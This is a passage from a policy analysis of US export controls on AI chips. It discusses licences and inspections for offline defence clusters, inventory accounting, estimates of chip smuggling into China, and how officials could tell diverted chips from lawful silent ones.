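BIS also lacks the power to refuse most of these sales. The November rule requires licences for three groups of countries that BIS treats as sensitive, plus the five it added for diversion risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten gives Europe as an example of a region where data centres can keep buying US chips for ordinary customers without a licence. BIS could therefore refuse a licence for a closed site in Singapore, but most European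 defence ministries would not need to apply for one.

A ban would also encourage concealment. A buyer who expects a refusal can describe the site as connected, take delivery, and disconnect it afterwards. The chips would then stop reporting, the owner would have a reason to hide them, and BIS would have no agreed way to check on them.

Exporters may themselves refuse to supply secret sites. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists an unknown delivery or installation address as a warning sign of diversion, according to Morgan Lewis. An exporter that ignores such signs can be liable for violations it had reason to know about, and in July 2025 one company agreed to a $140 million penalty in a case based on that standard. A ministry that withholds its address for good reasons therefore looks like a front company to a cautious sales department. BIS could solve this by holding the address itself and giving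 the exporter a letter confirming that the site is approved.

Refusal works best for buyers who reject every check. For closed sites in general, a substitute check is the better rule, because it is the only option that gives BIS a chance of noticing missing chips while the owner keeps the network closed. BIS can then base the strictness of the check on the owner's record. An allied ministry might get two visits a year, while an unknown company in a high-risk country might have to accept frequent visits and an offline licence.

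### Defining "offline" and testing the claim

The definition should depend on whether messages can pass in both directions, because that is what a ping needs. A workable version would read:

> A cluster is offline if no two-way electronic path, wired or wireless, direct or relayed, connects its chips to any system outside the declared premises.

This wording excludes clusters with a live proxy or jump host, and isolated cloud regions that span several buildings. One-way links would remain lawful if the owner declares each one. Two one-way links in opposite directions should count as a two-way path unless a person reviews everything that goes out.

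Testing the claim that a site is offline matters because a site with an ordinary connection can answer a normal ping and needs no special terms. A hidden connection also means that a local landmark might be exchanging messages with chips somewhere else.

The fullest public account of how to rule out hidden links is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. It considers an owner who has agreed to monitoring under a future AI treaty but will exploit any gap if the risk of being caught is low. It surveys the physical ways data could leave a building, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water. The proposed defence combines metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on the power lines, sensors, jamming, guards and unannounced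 inspections. Each layer limits how fast data could leak past the others.

The survey estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a unit of eight Nvidia racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Those racks hold 576 chips, so a 2,000-chip site would need four units, costing $140,000 to $600,000 in total. These figures exclude guards and any dismantling of hardware. The estimate is preliminary because it comes from a three-week study and nobody has built a prototype. The study's author recommends testing a prototype against skilled attackers before anyone relies on the design.

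A location check needs much less than this. MIRI aims to hold leaks to a few kilobits per second, because a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to copy at 5 kilobits per second. That limit alone is too loose for location checks, since a signed reply is under 1,000 bits, but a time limit on replies makes up for it. A common 768-bit signature would take about 150 milliseconds to send at 5 kilobits per second, while a chip in the same building should reply within a few milliseconds. If the landmark rejects any reply that takes longer than 20 milliseconds, a signature sent over such a slow link would arrive too late.

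Faster hidden links would need a cable, a fibre or a strong radio signal, and inspectors can look for those. Before approval they should:

1. obtain a drawing of every cable, fibre and pipe that crosses the boundary
2. walk the boundary and match what they find against the drawing
3. send test traffic in both directions through each declared one-way link
4. ask staff to show how the last software update came in
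5. repeat the walk, without the drawing's author, at a later visit

A classified site has probably done most of this for its own protection. Its security officers fear leaks more than BIS does, and the building may already have shielding and filters that meet government standards. The inspector could start with the site's accreditation records. A factory with a closed rack is unlikely to have such records, so inspectors there would have to do the whole walk themselves, which should not take long for a single room.

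### Limiting the size and naming who answers for it

Without a cap, the owner of an approved site could launder chips by ordering more than the site needs and sending the surplus elsewhere. The cap should cover installed chips and spares together, and apply to all of an owner's sites combined, so that nobody can multiply the allowance by splitting one cluster among several rooms.

It should also count computing power, since a newer chip may do the work of several older ones. The November rule measures this in total processing performance (TPP), which is based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. The rule requires a licence when a data centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*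 (2026). This works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

The same figure could be the threshold between light and full terms. BIS has already judged that Chinese companies' access to more than 12 million TPP at one site deserves a licence review. An owner whose closed sites hold less than that in total could file an inventory and receive an occasional visit. A larger owner would have a landmark on site and regular visits. BIS would still need to check who controls the small owners.

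A cap on chips also has to match the building's capacity. The May 2025 guidance treats it as a warning sign if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it has ordered. It recommends extra scrutiny of sites with 10 megawatts or more. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 2,000 chips need about 4 megawatts. An inspector can compare that figure with the building's electricity supply without learning anything about the work inside.

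The approval should name one operator, meaning the organisation with physical control of the chips, and one official who signs for it. Where a company runs the site for a ministry, both should sign, because the company is easier to fine than the ministry. The 2024 programme treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, so the owner had to tell BIS promptly about any important change. A new contractor, a move to another building or a plan to connect the network should all count as important changes.

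Penalties are hard to apply when the owner is a government, because BIS is unlikely to prosecute a foreign defence official. BIS can stop the supply of new chips and spares. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce has also warned it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting organisations. Those measures are too severe for a missing server in an allied country, so the agreement should provide smaller ones, such as an extra visit or a pause in deliveries.

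### Inventory dates, repairs and resale

The 2024 programme set reporting dates of 15 July for the first half of the year and 15 January for the second. The first period ends on 30 June and the second begins on the same day, so a chip that arrived on 30 June would belong in both reports. A new rule should avoid this small mistake. The programme also asked for the items received and the current inventory, but not for serial numbers or an account of what had happened to missing items.

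A better report is a balance. For each half-year the operator would state

*expected stock* = *opening stock* + *received* − *destroyed* − *transferred*

and compare the result with a physical count on the last day of the period, with serial numbers attached. Chips awaiting destruction stay in the stock until a witness signs for them. Fixed dates suit this kind of bookkeeping, since the count has to match the accounts on a known day. The short-notice visits should fall on other dates.

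Repairs need their own clause because a replacement chip arrives as a new export. The operator should match each replacement to the serial number of the chip it replaces. Otherwise, orders for spares could slowly increase the site's stock of chips while each delivery looked routine. If a board can leave the site for repair, it should stay on the operator's account until the repairer confirms receipt.

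The 2024 programme barred transfers within the country except between one owner's approved sites. Closed sites need a slightly looser resale rule because ministries sell old equipment. Each chip's exemption from pings should end when it leaves the site, just as safeguards resume when nuclear material returns to peaceful use. The buyer would then have, say, 30 days to connect the chip and let an ordinary landmark check it at the new address. The seller would stay responsible for the chip until that check is done, which gives the seller a reason to choose buyers carefully.

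The risk is greatest when a site closes, because thousands of chips leave at once and the staff who knew the records move on. The operator should give 90 days' notice and accept a full count before any chips leave. The account would stay open until every serial number had a destination or a destruction record.

### When the exemption ends

An approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, so that an owner who loses interest doesn't keep it by default. It should end earlier if the site gains a two-way connection, if control passes to another organisation, or if the owner refuses a visit and offers no alternative.

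The 2024 programme also released owners from its conditions once an item no longer needed a licence, but it did not excuse earlier violations. The same approach suits defence machines, which may run for a decade. Once a chip is too old to fall under the tracking rule, the owner can stop counting it, but the records stay open to review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has withdrawn this kind of status before. In 2025, under the older scheme, its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed Samsung, SK hynix and a former Intel plant in Dalian from the approved list for China, effective 120 days after publication. That much notice was reasonable for factories, which can't move in four months, but a cluster can be moved in that time. Notice to a closed site should therefore come with an immediate chip count and a freeze on transfers. If the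 reason is a suspected loss of chips, inspectors should arrive at the same time as the notice.

A site that lost its status could keep running its existing chips. Its owner would lose access to new chips and replacement parts, but that might take more than a year to hurt a site with good stocks. Losing access would not deter an owner who had already decided to sell the chips.

### A 2,000-chip allied defence cluster

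A European defence ministry orders 2,100 chips of the H200 class, 2,000 for 250 servers and 100 as spares. Together they total about 33.6 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold in the November rule. The country is outside the licensing groups and the cluster will serve no outside customers, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. BIS's authority to impose conditions would have to come from the Chip Security Act, if the final law keeps Commerce's power to set the method for each party.

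The ministry tells BIS the address in confidence, and BIS sends the manufacturer a letter confirming that the buyer is approved for up to 2,100 chips. Commerce's regulations would need to allow such letters. The ministry names the head of its computing service as the responsible official. It agrees to a landmark inside the building and to two balances and two visits a year, and it reserves the right to cover everything except the servers the inspectors select.

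The ministry objects to American inspectors, so officials from another ally, with a clearance that the ministry already recognises, could count the chips and report the result to BIS. ABACC uses a similar arrangement for nuclear facilities, with Argentine inspectors visiting Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visiting Argentine ones. BIS would have to trust the allied officials, but they would have less reason than the ministry's own staff to hide a loss.

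The first year's accounts might look like this, with 5% of the installed chips failing over the year:

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Received as replacements | 50 | 50 |
| Destroyed before a witness | 50 | 50 |
| Sold to a university | 0 | 300 |
| Expected stock | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| Counted stock | 2,100 | 1,788 |
| Missing | 0 | 12 |

The 12 missing chips are worth roughly $600,000 at $50,000 each. A visit would probably not have revealed the shortfall, because inspectors drawing 58 serial numbers from the list of 1,800 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of picking one of the 12. The ministry's own count revealed it, so the balance is useful even though it depends on an honest count. The agreement gives the ministry 30 days to explain. The most likely explanations are that someone shredded boards without recording it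 or that the university's delivery was miscounted. If the university has 312 chips and can show their signatures, the matter is closed.

A site exemption would have left BIS unaware of both the sale and the shortage. An exemption for the ministry would have done the same unless it required inventories. Refusing the export would have cost the manufacturer an order of about $105 million.

The 300 chips at the university are on a connected network, so they must answer an ordinary ping within 30 days. If 280 do, the ministry remains responsible for the other 20 until the university shows where they are. The ministry's cap also falls from 2,100 to 1,800. Otherwise the ministry could order 300 replacements for the chips it sold, and then sell those too.

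## Telling a diverted cluster from a lawful one that is silent

The ministry in that example counted its own chips and reported that 12 were missing, whereas a smuggler would report nothing. The evasion claim is that somebody can divert chips, keep them off any network that a landmark server can reach, and go on using them. If the rule only detects diversion and never disables a chip, the holder loses no computing time by missing a check.

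A diverted chip that never answers tracking checks would keep working until it broke. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's tracking software can't disable a chip.

### What silence hides

If a silent chip has been moved, BIS can't tell whether it is in Shenzhen or in the next building. But if BIS keeps a record of where each chip should be, the chip is missing from its recorded address either way, and the buyer who took delivery has to account for it.

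In the Malaysian case, BIS wouldn't have learned from the silence that the 2,400 chips had gone to China. But it would have known who bought them, who sold them and who rented out the space, and it could have asked the buyer to show it the chips.

When tracking can detect diversion but not disable the chips, the consequences fall on the buyer, and a shell company has little to lose beyond its next delivery. This kind of tracking therefore works best against buyers who need repeat orders. If exporters withheld each delivery until the buyer had accounted for the previous one, a shell company could divert only one batch before its supply stopped. BIS could limit that loss by asking for smaller first deliveries to unknown buyers.

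### How much diversion there is

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips provided about 10% of the AI training compute that China acquired that year.

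The estimate combines two smuggling routes, weighted by probability. It breaks each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year, and takes values for these from press investigations and online listings. It is an extrapolation from known cases, not a count.

The listings show how soft some of the inputs are. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards on three Chinese websites. Some sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying these out gives

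57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

which matches their figure of around 100,000 chips in stock. The sum treats sellers who gave no number as if they had as much stock as those who did, and it counts a chip twice if two sellers advertise it. Some listings are probably fake, as the paper acknowledges, while the largest deals probably never appear online. The errors therefore run in both directions.

In October 2023, the same researchers saw an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median is 11 times as high, mainly because journalists had since uncovered much larger deals. The later estimate is good evidence that diversion is a large problem, but it is too uncertain to show whether a new rule has reduced it. CSET concluded in September 2026 that diversion is indisputable but its volume remains unknown.

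Prosecutors have since described a larger operation than any in the CNAS paper, though they have not yet proved it in court. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, two of them its employees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent massive quantities of them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which is about 10,000 chips at the Malaysian order's price of $50,000 each. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

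In a separate case, Singapore prosecutors have charged a company director over 917 servers that two firms bought in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be about 7,300.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much less conclusive. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped move chips to China, but they have disclosed no charges against it, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, and Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry has investigated for months without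 establishing whether any of the hardware was re-exported.

Other reports leave more doubt. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 and found unused racks and no Nvidia chips, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Megaspeed's largest Malaysian landlord has ended its contract, and ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed* leaves open what happened to the servers there. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The unused racks may never have held chips, and a correct count on one day can't show where chips are a year later.

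### Known cases did not need offline operation

None of these cases describes anyone keeping chips offline to avoid a location check. No such check was compulsory at the time, because Nvidia did not start requiring some customers to use its software until November 2026. The Malaysian buyer and the company in the Supermicro case had to satisfy human inspectors, and allegedly prepared for them, the buyer by renting data centre space and the company by using thousands of replica servers.

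The buyers inside China often weren't hiding either. In government records, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. These buyers evidently didn't expect the purchases to cause them trouble.

The evasion claim is a prediction about what smugglers will do once pings are compulsory. It is reasonable, because the smugglers in these cases adapted to whatever inspection they faced, but the record doesn't show how many could run a cluster offline for years.

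A location check also can't address every way that a Chinese company obtains computing power. Many cloud companies in Southeast Asia rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers over the internet. A ping would correctly place those chips in Malaysia, for example, and they would pass the check. BIS dealt with these rentals through the licence rule it issued in November.

### What it costs to run a diverted cluster

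To keep its work secret, a lawful offline site has to go through slow reviews, use staff with security clearances and shred boards. A holder of diverted chips avoids most of this but faces other difficulties, and how serious they are depends on what the cluster is for.

A 2,400-chip cluster would need an estimated three to eight replacements a month. A smuggler can't get them under warranty, but China's second-hand market can supply them, as the 75 listings for single cards suggest. Grunewald and Fist also found Chinese retailers advertising servers from Chinese manufacturers with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests that loose parts arrive from abroad and local firms assemble them.

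Independent repair shops are another reason BIS shouldn't expect a lack of parts to shut down a diverted cluster in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. At that rate, a single workshop could in principle serve dozens of clusters the size of the Malaysian one. The firms' success rate isn't public, and they may be unable to fix some failures.

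Losing access to the manufacturer's engineers probably matters more, at least for training. It took five companies to trace the storage fault in Lablup's cluster. A smuggler running one training job on thousands of chips would have to solve such problems with local staff. A cluster that only runs a finished model has fewer such problems, because each server can work largely on its own.

Software is a smaller burden, because the holder can stay on the internet for updates. Disconnecting completely would end any business with remote customers. Suppose 2,400 chips rent for $2 an hour each, an assumed price, and are always busy. Over a year the holder would lose

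2,400 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $42 million

or about a third of the $120 million that the chips cost. A rental company could hardly accept that. A military laboratory, or a company training its own models, would lose nothing because it has no remote customers. Export controls aim mainly at users of that kind, so the cost falls most lightly on the buyers that Washington worries about most.

Both kinds of site depend on their staff keeping quiet. Employees at a weapons laboratory face prosecution if they disclose what it does, while the technicians, drivers and brokers around a diverted cluster may have more to gain by talking. Eight chip smugglers have already given interviews to The Information, the news site that uncovered the Malaysian case.

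### What outsiders can still see

A large cluster that is silent on the network still leaves other traces, and trade records are the most systematic of these. C4ADS used them to find 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than 0.3% of the $5 billion to $7 billion at which the CAIS Action Fund values the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate. The periods and chip models differ, but the gap is far too wide for trade records alone to distinguish diverted clusters from lawful ones.

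Chinese tenders are few, but each one names a buyer. The 56 chips that C4ADS found cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Private companies and secret military units don't have to publish their purchases, so tenders mostly reveal public bodies that buy in small numbers.

A silent cluster still needs electricity. At 2 kilowatts a chip, a cluster of 2,400 needs nearly 5 megawatts, which an existing industrial building might already have. A cluster of 50,000 needs about 100 megawatts, and the substation and cooling plant for that are visible in satellite images. In China, though, these signs show only that somebody has built a data centre, which could contain Huawei's AI chips. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating on site.

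Power data are more useful for checking the address where chips are supposed to be. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips at $50,000 each, which would need 100 megawatts to run. Prosecutors allege that the replicas stood in a rented warehouse. If so, an official who asked the buyer for its power contracts would have learned that the real servers were either idle, which would be unusual after a $2.5 billion purchase, or somewhere else.

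Landlords and lenders hold similar records. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts reserved at one Malaysian site, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts from another landlord. Together that is enough for about 43,000 chips. At $50,000 each, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would be about 92,000 chips. The difference doesn't show that any chips left, because Megaspeed may lease space that the press hasn't reported, and its imports may include networking equipment and hardware awaiting installation. An investigator could check by asking for a list of every lease.

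Company filings can also show who finances a buyer. Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business as collateral to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted controlled chips. A loan from a Chinese company would justify a closer look at a site whose chips had stopped replying, but it isn't evidence of smuggling.

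US authorities have also put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters report described in Crouse (2025), *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. A tracker works even if the chip doesn't respond to queries, but it covers only one shipment for a limited time, so investigators need some other reason to choose that shipment.

Informants can name the person who has the chips now, which none of these records do. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay for such reports, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud. That programme has helped the commission collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar programme for export violations. Rewards would probably work better in Singapore or Malaysia than in China,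 where informants risk punishment by the state.

### How likely a silent chip is to be diverted

An official can't investigate every silent chip at once, so it helps to estimate what share of them smugglers have diverted. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose US companies have exported 500,000 chips under a tracking rule. Lawful owners keep 25,000 of them offline, smugglers have diverted 5,000, and the other 470,000 answer their pings. The probability that a silent chip is diverted is

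5,000 / (25,000 + 5,000) ≈ 17%

Five out of six investigations that started from silence alone would lead to a lawful owner. Now suppose auditors have visited the lawful sites and confirmed 23,000 of their chips, which go into a registry of offline sites. Only 2,000 lawful chips remain unexplained, and the probability becomes

5,000 / (2,000 + 5,000) ≈ 71%

The improvement comes entirely from the registry, which takes 23,000 lawful chips off the suspect list. The diverted chips are as silent as before, and the pings are no more accurate.

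Ordinary faults make the picture less clear. The table adds them, along with a case in which diversion is rarer.

| Situation | Diverted | Lawful offline, not yet audited | Connected but faulty | Share of unexplained silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registry | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 17% |
| Registry covers 23,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 71% |
| Same registry, 1% of connected chips faulty | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,700 | 43% |
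| Same, after owners fix nine faults in ten | 5,000 | 2,000 | 470 | 67% |
| Same registry, no faults, fewer diverted | 500 | 2,000 | 0 | 20% |

Giving owners time to repair a fault therefore helps BIS as well as the owner, because it raises the share from 43% to 67% without any visits. In the last row, where diversion is rare, four out of five unexplained chips are lawful even with a good registry, so silence does not prove diversion.

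The registry needs audits. Suppose smugglers registered 1,000 of the 5,000 diverted chips as belonging to a secret site. The share of diverted chips among the rest would be 4,000 out of 6,000, or 67%, which is almost as high as before, but BIS would have stopped looking for the other 1,000. An owner's claim to run an offline site should prompt a visit, and the site's chips should enter the registry only after that visit.

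Chips also go silent in groups, so the odds that a silent site is diverted can differ greatly from the odds that a silent chip is. Suppose the 5,000 diverted chips are in two clusters of 2,500, and the 2,000 unexplained lawful chips are spread across 20 sites of 100. A randomly chosen site would have a 9% chance of being a diverted cluster (2 out of 22). Visiting the largest sites first would find both clusters in two visits.

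Size is less useful as a sign of diversion if the diverted chips were sold to many small buyers. BIS would then have to look for links between the buyers, such as a shared director, lender or address. When it blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it also blacklisted six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that it considered linked to the company.

### When a site stops accounting for its chips

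The Megaspeed case shows how long a response can take. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The blacklisting followed 17 months later. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks. A hold on further deliveries therefore has to come before BIS knows whether anyone has done anything wrong.

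One workable sequence, with time limits that Commerce could adjust, would be:

1. On the day the replies stop, check whether the landmark or the network is at fault, and whether other sites went quiet at the same time. Look up the site in the registry of offline sites. For a closed site, the equivalent signal is a late inventory or a fall in the monthly count.
2. Check the chip model. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia's tool can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so an older Hopper chip may have an innocent reason for failing a check of its identity.
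3. Within two days, contact the operator through details that BIS already holds, and ask for the cause. Hold deliveries of additional chips. Let like-for-like replacements through if the operator can show the failed boards, because the repair may depend on them.
4. Allow 14 days for repair at a connected site and 30 at a closed one, where a fault report has to pass a review before it can leave. The June text already promises companies a reasonable time for this. An allied ministry that explains the delay can have an extension, but a new company with no other business shouldn't get one automatically.
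5. During that time, ask the exporter for serial numbers and delivery records, the landlord for the lease and power use, and the host country's customs service for any re-export. Nvidia has announced its own site checks after delivery, so BIS can ask for those reports too.
6. If the explanation fails or never comes, visit at short notice and have a sample of the chips sign a fresh random value. If they are all there, correct the record and release the held deliveries.
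7. If chips are missing, refer the case to the Justice Department and the host country's police, and ask the manufacturer to stop sales to the buyer and any linked companies. BIS can then add them to the Entity List, after which it will normally refuse them a licence for new chips.

The visit should come before the blacklisting if possible, because a blacklisting can scatter the evidence. After Megaspeed's listing, the landlord DayOne told its banks that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. A tenant that loses its building has to move its servers, and a later inspector can't easily tell a forced move from a diversion. BIS could ask the landlord to allow a full count before any equipment leaves.

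None of these steps brings back a chip that is already in China. The serial numbers should still stay on a watch list indefinitely, because a later buyer may connect a chip to the internet without knowing its history. A single signed reply would identify the chip, and BIS could then trace it to the company that last had to account for it.
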